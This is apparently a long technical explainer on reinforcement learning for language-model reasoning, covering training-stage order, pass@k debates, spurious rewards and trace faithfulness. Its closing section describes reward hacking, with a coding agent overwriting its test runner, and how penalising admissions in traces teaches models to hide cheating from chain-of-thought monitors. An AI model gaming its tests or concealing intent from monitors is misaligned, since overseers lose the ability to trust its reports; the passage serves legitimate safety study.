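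The final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training raised its AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper calls the stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal, but the model's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points. Most of the stage used no preference rewards, so this rise may come from further training with rewards based on answer checks. The finished model still scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO, a mathematics benchmark.

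Gains on benchmarks scored by a model may overstate how much more people liked R1. On ArenaHard, another such benchmark, the score rose from 75.6% to 92.3% in the final stage, but V3 had used ArenaHard's prompt format to choose between answers for the reward model's training set. R1 also did well with human users on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. A week after its release, it shared first place there in a ranking adjusted for style.

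### Other orders

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, put preference training before RLVR. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If that policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

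$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. The constant cancels.

The table shows the percentage scores of the largest Tülu 3 model (405 billion parameters) after each stage. The last column also includes benchmarks not shown here.

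| After | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.4 | 93.6 | 82.4 | 30.4 | 77.5 |
| DPO | 59.9 | 94.2 | 85.0 | 49.8 | 79.6 |
| RLVR | 67.3 | 95.5 | 86.0 | 51.4 | 80.7 |

DPO greatly raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the answers, but lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points. RLVR then raised the MATH score by 7.4 points while keeping the AlpacaEval gain. When preference training comes first, a later stage can repair the damage to reasoning. DeepSeek trained on preferences last and instead tried to prevent the damage by limiting the number of training steps and keeping the answer checks.

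Alibaba trained Qwen3 in four stages. The third stage, fusion, trained one model both to reason at length and to answer directly. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a supervised fine-tuning dataset that includes successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement learning runs.

| Model | Stages in order, with their rewards |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT → DPO on preference pairs → RL with checks of answers and instructions |
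| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT → RL with answer checks and a language reward → SFT → RL with both, plus preference rewards |
| Qwen3 (2025) | SFT on long reasoning traces → RL on reasoning → fusion → RL on general tasks |
| Solar Open (2026) | Preliminary RL → SFT on selected traces, including successes from those runs → RL |

All four pipelines use SFT before their main reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek and Solar Open also use earlier reinforcement learning to produce SFT data. The order of the stages doesn't show how much each one contributes, because the data also change between stages. Measuring each stage's contribution takes experiments that train the same model in different ways on similar tasks.

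### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each kind of training carries over to new rules. In one task, a model must combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13.

Under the training rule, a king counts as 10, so a king, a 2, a 4 and an 8 can make 24 as 10 + 2 + 4 + 8. Under the test rule, the king counts as 13 and the same sum gives 27, so a model that has memorised the old equation will fail. One solution is now 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

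The second task was to follow directions through a city. In training, the model chose from compass directions such as "north", and in the test it had to use relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text version and an image version. The table shows scores under the new rules for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

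| Task under new rules | Before (%) | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT hurt performance most on the navigation tasks, probably because the model kept giving compass directions. Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, though the model still solved only about one hand in seven.

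The contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. Chu and colleagues started the reinforcement learning runs from a model already trained with SFT, which they found necessary to stabilise its output format. During these runs, the model also received feedback from a verifier on wrong answers and could try again. Allowing more tries improved generalisation, so some of reinforcement learning's advantage may come from practice in correcting mistakes.

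The choice of SFT data matters too. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that work with images and text, and tries to make SFT generalize as well as RL by filtering the SFT data. It also cites evidence that SFT on a stronger model's outputs can beat RL in small models, as it did in DeepSeek's experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### The same questions, taught two ways

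*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence). In one example, Brad gazes into a fountain, then walks away whistling. The model must decide whether he made a wish with a penny or on a shooting star.

The researchers built a training pool of 2,400 examples and generated a written rationale for each question for SFT. The reinforcement learning version used the same pool but rewarded only correct answers. The SFT and reinforcement learning versions started from the same model, used the same answer format and updated the same kind of small add-on to the model's parameters. A third version used the same reward on a similar number of deductive and general reasoning questions. The table shows the average change on 11 tasks outside the training set.

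| Training | Qwen3-4B (points) | R1-distilled Qwen 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on synthetic rationales | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correctness reward, abductive questions | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| Correctness reward, general reasoning questions | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT on all 11 tasks for the first model and on 9 for the second. But much of the gain came from one set of murder mysteries, where the two models' scores rose by 21 and 30 points. Without that set, the correctness reward's average gains fall to 4.4 and 1.1 points, and its leads over SFT are 5.1 and 1.9 points.

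In the third row, training with the same reward on different questions made both models worse on these tasks, so reinforcement learning does not always generalise by itself.

The two models may also have had little left to learn from SFT, since both had already been trained extensively on reasoning, and synthetic rationales don't necessarily show better reasoning than a model's own. A base model that can't yet produce the required format or solve any of the questions would need SFT much more.

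### Too much SFT before reinforcement learning

SFT can improve a model's scores but leave it harder to improve with reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*When RL Fails after SFT*, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 or 32 passes through the data, then trained both versions with the same GRPO settings. The score in the table is the mean of two averages, one for five mathematics benchmarks and one for three benchmarks on science and general knowledge.

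| SFT | Score before GRPO (%) | Score after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |

The SFT model that scored higher before GRPO scored lower after it, so choosing the model with the best SFT test scores would have been a mistake. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Kang and co-authors that also found that SFT scores do not reliably predict performance after reinforcement learning.

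The longer training had made the model overconfident. Its average *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after two passes. Liu and colleagues sampled eight attempts per question. If solving a question depends on a token with a probability of 5%, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight attempts will include it. If the token's probability is 0.1%, that chance falls to 0.8%, so GRPO would rarely have a success to reinforce.

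Besides the difficulty with sampling, the overtrained model responded less to further training, which Liu and colleagues call a loss of *plasticity*. During GRPO, its gradients were larger, but its parameters moved less and its reward improved less.

Thirty-two passes, with no weight decay and a learning rate that never fell, is an extreme case. DeepSeek used two or three passes in each SFT stage. Still, the experiment suggests that a cold start should end before the policy becomes nearly certain of every token. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from other work. Reinforcement learning can recover some of the performance on unfamiliar tasks that a model loses during SFT, but not all of it once SFT has caused severe overfitting.

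The content of the SFT data matters as well as the amount. In synthetic tasks that Hu and colleagues review, models generalised well if SFT had taught them separate basic skills before reinforcement learning, and poorly if it had taught them complete reasoning traces. Solar Open's developers similarly say their SFT stage should teach basic reasoning skills for reinforcement learning to combine later.

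### Repairing an overtrained model

Liu and colleagues' repair, Rejuvenation, changes the model between SFT and reinforcement learning.

1. Average the overtrained model with the original base model, using $\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this halves every change that SFT made.
2. Find the tokens where SFT changed the model's certainty most, and the neurons (small units of the network) that contribute most to those tokens' scores.
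3. Reset those neurons to their values in the base model. The default setting selects the top 1% for each token.

The repaired model scored only 5.4% before GRPO, lower than either version in the table, but 17.5% afterwards. Most of the benefit came from averaging. Without any reset, the model still scored 17.0% after GRPO, the same as the model with two passes of SFT.

The benefit of resetting neurons is less clear. Selecting 1% of them for each token scored half a point higher than averaging alone, but selecting 0.5% or 4% scored lower than averaging alone, at 16.7% and 15.6%. Liu and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks as their main results, so the gain at 1% may be partly due to chance.

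They also tried the repair on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that used tools in simulated customer service. After GRPO, the moderately trained version succeeded on 78.3% of retail tasks, the overtrained version on 70.3% and the repaired version on 77.0%. On airline tasks, the overtrained version did best at 19.9%, followed by the repaired version at 17.5% and the moderately trained version at 16.1%. The paper says that the repair matched or beat moderate SFT on both sets of tasks, but the repaired version's retail score was 1.3 percentage points lower.

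The repair can help even without severe overtraining, but it can also weaken the skill that SFT was meant to teach. When Liu and colleagues applied it to the model with two passes of SFT, the model's average after GRPO rose from 14.1% to 16.3% on science and general knowledge but fell from 20.0% to 18.9% on mathematics.

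## Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability

Reinforcement learning alone made DeepSeek-R1-Zero about five times as accurate on AIME 2024. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or become reliable on problems it used to solve only occasionally. To find out which, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once.

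### Many attempts at each problem

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

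The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 8, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/8 into the first formula gives 68%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@$k$.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, the figures are 90% and 0%.

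| Attempts ($k$) | Base model, pass@k (%) | Trained model, pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| 64 | 86.3 | 50.0 |
| 256 | 99.7 | 50.0 |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt. With seven or more attempts, the base model is ahead because it sometimes solves the second problem, which the trained model never solves.

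### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In mathematics, the team compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions of the same models trained on correctness rewards, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems in the first few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

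They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, and tested it on another 821.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training set (%) | Pass@256, training set (%) | Pass@1, test set (%) | Pass@256, test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

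After step 150, the policy's single-attempt accuracy rose 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on new ones, and its pass@256 on new problems fell 4.4 points.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RLVR, it solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample and adds no fundamentally new ones. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1's traces scored well above its base model at every $k$.

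Their evidence that training adds little ability is stronger than their evidence that it removes any. When they ran six reinforcement learning methods in the same setup, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test set ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model.

### What a KL penalty allows

The best policy under a KL penalty gives some theoretical support to this conclusion. With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula from the first section multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves wrong answers alone, and then rescales. If the reference model answers correctly with probability $p$, the best policy's probability $p^*$ satisfies

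$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier is about 148, which raises a 2% success rate to 75% and a 30% success rate to 98%. Because all correct answers get the same multiplier, their probabilities relative to each other don't change. If the reference model uses one valid method ten times as often as another, so does the best policy. If $p = 0$, the success rate stays at 0.

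This explains why training might not add new solutions, but not why it would lose existing ones. The best policy does better than the reference model on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves, including the one at 2%, so the losses must come from where real training departs from the formula. GRPO rarely reinforces a solution that the policy finds on only 2% of attempts, because most groups of samples don't contain it. Updates on other problems change the same parameters and can make that solution even rarer.

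Yue and colleagues also trained most of their own models without a KL penalty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified version of that case and finds that the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, so it can lose a less common method that works.

A very small penalty places almost no limit on what a policy can learn. R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001 gives a multiplier of $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so a multiplier of that size could make almost any correct answer nearly certain. The remaining limit is whether the policy ever writes a correct answer during training. Practice on other problems can help it do so, but the formula treats each problem separately. Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did, loosens the penalty further. With $\beta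 = 0.2$, a second round that starts from 75% ends above 99%.

### Correct answers from guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the base models' successes that come only after many tries are lucky in this way. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

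They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from the DAPO project with its base model, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every $k$ up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and it had none on Minerva.

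Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average if it leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. In the pens problem, the invalid solutions B, C and D have a negative advantage on average, but training still reinforces C as strongly as A. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the policy answered most of the easier training problems correctly after 180 steps, but many of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

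Guessing probably does not explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest problems their models had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case. They also found the crossover in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test. The manual checks cover few problems, but the evidence from Wen and colleagues is also limited, since it comes from a single pair of models and an automated judge.

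### Longer training

Another objection is that most experiments stop too early. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and co-authors, argues that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. According to Wen and colleagues, the paper reports reasoning patterns that emerged during training, but also acknowledges some loss in pass@k.

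A separate report from NVIDIA, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes how to keep a long training run going. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When progress stalled or scores fell, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. Average single-attempt (pass@1) scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these scores don't show whether the model could solve more problems given many attempts.

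More steps alone aren't enough, since pass@256 kept falling during the 450-step run on 2,000 problems. NVIDIA's run used far more varied data and several measures to keep the policy's attempts diverse, including a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, which the team found helpful. Yue and colleagues tried a coefficient of 0.001 and got about the same pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than without the penalty. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Yue and colleagues started from a base model, while NVIDIA started from a model that already wrote long reasoning traces.

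*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by describing shrinkage and expansion of the capability boundary as two stages of training. It warns against concentrating too much probability on a few solutions and suggests prolonging training by learning only from attempts that did worse than the rest of their group. Lowering the probability of a failed attempt leaves more probability for all the alternatives, including rare ones.

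### Starting from problems the model just fails to solve

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gets no signal, so a model learns least from problems just beyond its ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by running a three-step cycle three times.

1. Sample 256 attempts per problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs before its first success.
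2. Choose 10 problems that the model solves only rarely and 10 that it just fails to solve, have a stronger model write solutions to them, and fine-tune on those solutions.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that is hard for the model but still includes enough successes to learn from.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models had left 538 problems unsolved, and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. In total, 350 problems were unsolved after training, so the trained models must have failed on 38 problems that the starting models could solve.

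The teacher's solutions bring in methods from outside the model, so the gain comes from imitation and reinforcement learning together. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. A DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had a pass@1 of zero on AIME 2024, although DeepSeek reported 55.5% for an older distilled model with 7 billion. The test settings probably lowered some models' scores, perhaps by cutting off long answers. If so, those models could already solve some of the problems counted as newly solved.

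### What pre-training had covered

Outsiders cannot easily check what a commercial-scale model saw in pre-training, so it is hard to say which abilities are new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this difficulty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models, with 100 million parameters each, from scratch on artificial word problems. A program could check every step of a solution, and an attempt counted as correct only if all its steps were right, which removes most of the concern about guessing.

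In pre-training, the models saw problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems of different lengths.

- On tests with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128.
- On longer tests, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations always raised pass@128, by up to 42%. The base model could solve problems of this length only some of the time.
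- Training on problems that were much easier or much harder than this did not reliably produce such gains.

A second experiment tested whether the models could apply the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning on the new setting failed when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data. When it made up 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, reinforcement learning enabled the models to combine familiar steps and solve problems with up to 20 operations.

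These results offer a good explanation for the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and code, which pre-training covers heavily, while several of the studies that report new abilities used artificial tasks. But Zhang, Neubig and Yue used tiny models and only arithmetic tasks, so the thresholds of 1% and 11 to 14 operations may not carry over to large models. They advise developers to train on problems that a model usually fails on one attempt but solves within many, such as the problem at 2% in the two-problem example.

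### A few decisions the base model would not make

Pass@k shows which problems a model can solve, but not how training changed its responses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for that change token by token. They used 120 AIME problems to test a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version of it trained with GRPO.

The main experiment used both the base model and the trained model to generate each response. At every position, a program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If they differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The top tokens differed at about 4% of positions, so the base model generated about 96% of the tokens.

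| How the response was written | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice where the two disagree | 14.7 |
| Trained model's choice where the two disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. The opening word alone, which the trained model used consistently, recovered 35%. The rest depended on later choices that simple rules couldn't reproduce. For example, forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions cut its accuracy to 4.5%. In the successful responses the researchers examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

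The "few decisions" are still about 250 tokens in an average response of 6,200. Each of these tokens also changes the text that the base model continues from, and the mixed responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested whether training only makes the base model's likely responses more likely, using a sampling method that favours whole responses to which the base model gives a high probability. On MATH-500 this method recovered 18% of the gain from training, and on AIME it did no better than always taking the most probable token. These results count against that explanation, but they don't rule out the kind of reweighting in the odds formula, which favours correct answers whether or not they were likely. The sampler left more AIME responses without a final answer, so part of its failure may be technical.

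With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, the same kind of crossover that Yue and colleagues had found. The mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The trained model had apparently learned choices that help on more problems than its pass@256 suggests, but lost the benefit because its attempts had become too similar. Its 16 responses to a problem had only 3.2 distinct openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the mixture.

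### Gains from random rewards

If a model improves when its reward carries no information about correctness, the reward can't have taught it which answers are right. The best-known evidence is the experiment mentioned in the section on answer checkers, from *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by Rulin Shao and co-authors. Rewarding each attempt at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math models also improved significantly with rewards for format alone and even with incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes one type of incorrect reward, which is given for matching a wrong answer that the model often produces.

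On these figures, information about correctness accounts for only 7.7 points. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations for the rest.

- Clipping may favour habits the model already has, because it holds back rare tokens more than common ones. Shao and co-authors think this strengthened Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have memorised the benchmark. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025, and in one study only correct rewards gave steady gains on a clean test.
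- Strong models may benefit from almost any further training of this kind. On this view, the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and models outside the Qwen family can improve too.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* supports the second explanation and proposes that the training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this for its own runs, because none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

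The effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo-2 model random tokens in place of a mathematics question and rewarded it by coin toss. When the prompt kept its instruction to show reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. A Qwen and a Llama model showed the same pattern. Memorisation of the benchmark can't easily explain why the instruction mattered so much. The instruction probably brought out useful behaviours that the model had already learned, and some of the random updates then reinforced them.

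A study that tests a new reward on one model family therefore needs a control run with random rewards, and preferably a benchmark newer than the model. Otherwise, researchers may credit the reward with ability that almost any training would have brought out. The effect on pass@k also varies between models. In tests by Cai and colleagues, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's average pass@256 by 14.2 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 14.9. Testing only one of these models could have misled a researcher about whether reinforcement learning generally expands or shrinks the range of problems a model can solve.

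## What correctness rewards leave out: faithful reasoning and calibrated confidence

Training can make a model's answers more accurate without making its traces a better account of how it reached them. A trace can differ in whether its steps are valid, whether the model's answer depends on it, and whether a reader can work out the answer from it. It can have some of these properties without the others, and an outcome reward measures none of them. All four rollouts below answer the pens problem with 15 and earn a reward of 1.

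| Trace | Valid steps? | Answer depends on it? | Reader can recover the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same text, from a model that would have answered 15 anyway | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 + 6 = 15 | No | Possibly | Yes |
| "Find the total, then subtract what she gave away" | Yes | Possibly | Not without the question |

Uesato and colleagues' trace error rate measures only whether the steps are valid. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it accurately reflects why the model gave its answer. For a trace to be faithful, the answer must depend on the written steps, but that isn't enough, because the trace can still leave out something else that influenced the answer.

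### Two measures of a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured dependence by cutting traces short. They keep the first $k$ of a trace's $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its original answer. *Causal importance* is the average difference between these probabilities and the one after the full trace:

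$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no events with probabilities $p_k$ and $p_T$. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Solution A of the pens problem has 10 tokens. Suppose one model gives 15 a probability of 0.1 until it has written 24, the fifth token, and a probability of 1 from then on. Each of the first four cuts contributes 0.76, so the causal importance is 4 × 0.76 / 10 = 0.30. A second model writes the same text, so a reader couldn't tell the two apart from their traces. But it already gives 15 a probability of 0.95 at those four cuts, so its causal importance is 0.01.

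Because the measure averages over tokens, it also depends on where in the trace the answer becomes clear. A model that solves the problem early and spends the rest of the trace checking its work scores lower than one that solves it only at the end.

The other measure, *sufficiency*, uses a second language model as the reader. A program first deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace. The reader then follows the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Solution A passes because "4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 =" leads to 15 either way. The vague plan in the table fails because the reader needs the question to find the numbers. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, since a trace can pass with steps missing. Solution C should pass too, because a reader told only to follow "9 + 6 =" will also get 15.

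### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. They chose tasks the model could already solve some of the time, and trained on 20,000 examples of each.

Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote the trace. Scores that started high tended to stay high, especially for sufficiency. In one geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations. In a task about rotating and cropping matrices, its accuracy could improve while its traces shrank to general plans. On a number puzzle, a Llama model of similar size reduced its entire trace to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

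To test whether these traces helped, the researchers trained the model again without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning version was 5.3 percentage points less accurate on average than the version that answered directly. Where at least one measure had ended high, the reasoning version was 18 points more accurate. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to preserve useful reasoning mainly on tasks that require it.

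Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57), but not clearly with gains in causal importance (0.17).

These are small models working on short puzzles, with at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter model more often ended with high sufficiency. Results were also better on harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, so the 50-point threshold isn't a general rule. The experiments show that outcome rewards can leave traces empty, but they don't show how often this happens in large models on problems they can't solve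 in one step.

### Two repairs

A short round of SFT helped a great deal. Yu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write solutions, as if teaching a student, for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning without the final answers, then ran the same reinforcement learning.

| Written traces used | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
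|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The model apparently could not find a usable way to reason about these tasks by itself, and a few dozen examples were enough to teach it one.

The other repair needs no written traces. It adds one of the two measures to the reward, as in

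$$R = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR},$$

where SR is the sufficiency of the rollout's trace. With a weight of 1, final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone, and rewarding either measure generally raised the other as well. One worry was that the model would copy the question into its trace so that the reader could solve the problem unaided. Sufficiency still rose when the researchers also deleted paraphrases of the question before testing.

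The weight $\alpha$ needs to be chosen carefully, because at $\alpha = 1$ a wrong answer with a clear trace gets the same reward as a right answer with an unclear one. The extra reward also gave the model no new information about the task, so it didn't reliably raise accuracy where the model had started near zero. The researchers could not repeat the sufficiency runs with other random seeds because of the cost of the reading model.

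### Grading the trace

Rewarding sufficiency means grading the reasoning trace, as process rewards also do. This conflicts with using traces to detect misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes monitors, automated systems that read a model's trace and flag signs of harmful behaviour. A trace may reveal an intention to misbehave that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. If training also grades the trace, the model may learn to keep the intention out of the trace too, while still misbehaving.

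Suppose a coding agent can pass its tests by overwriting the program that runs them. In a group of four rollouts, two try honestly and fail, one overwrites that program and says so in its trace, and one overwrites it without saying so.

| Rollout | Advantage, outcome reward | Advantage with a penalty of 1 for the admission |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure (two rollouts) | −1 | −0.58 |
| Cheats and admits it | +1 | −0.58 |
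| Cheats silently | +1 | +1.73 |

The outcome reward reinforces cheating whether or not the reasoning trace reveals it. Adding a penalty for traces that reveal cheating makes it most rewarding to cheat without mentioning it. In 2025, Baker and co-authors at OpenAI reported that this kind of penalty can teach a model to conceal its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

OpenAI considers it a mistake to grade reasoning traces, but has done so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's own account of the problem. Some language models that scored rollouts for recent OpenAI models could see the traces. This affected 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar error, which exposed traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

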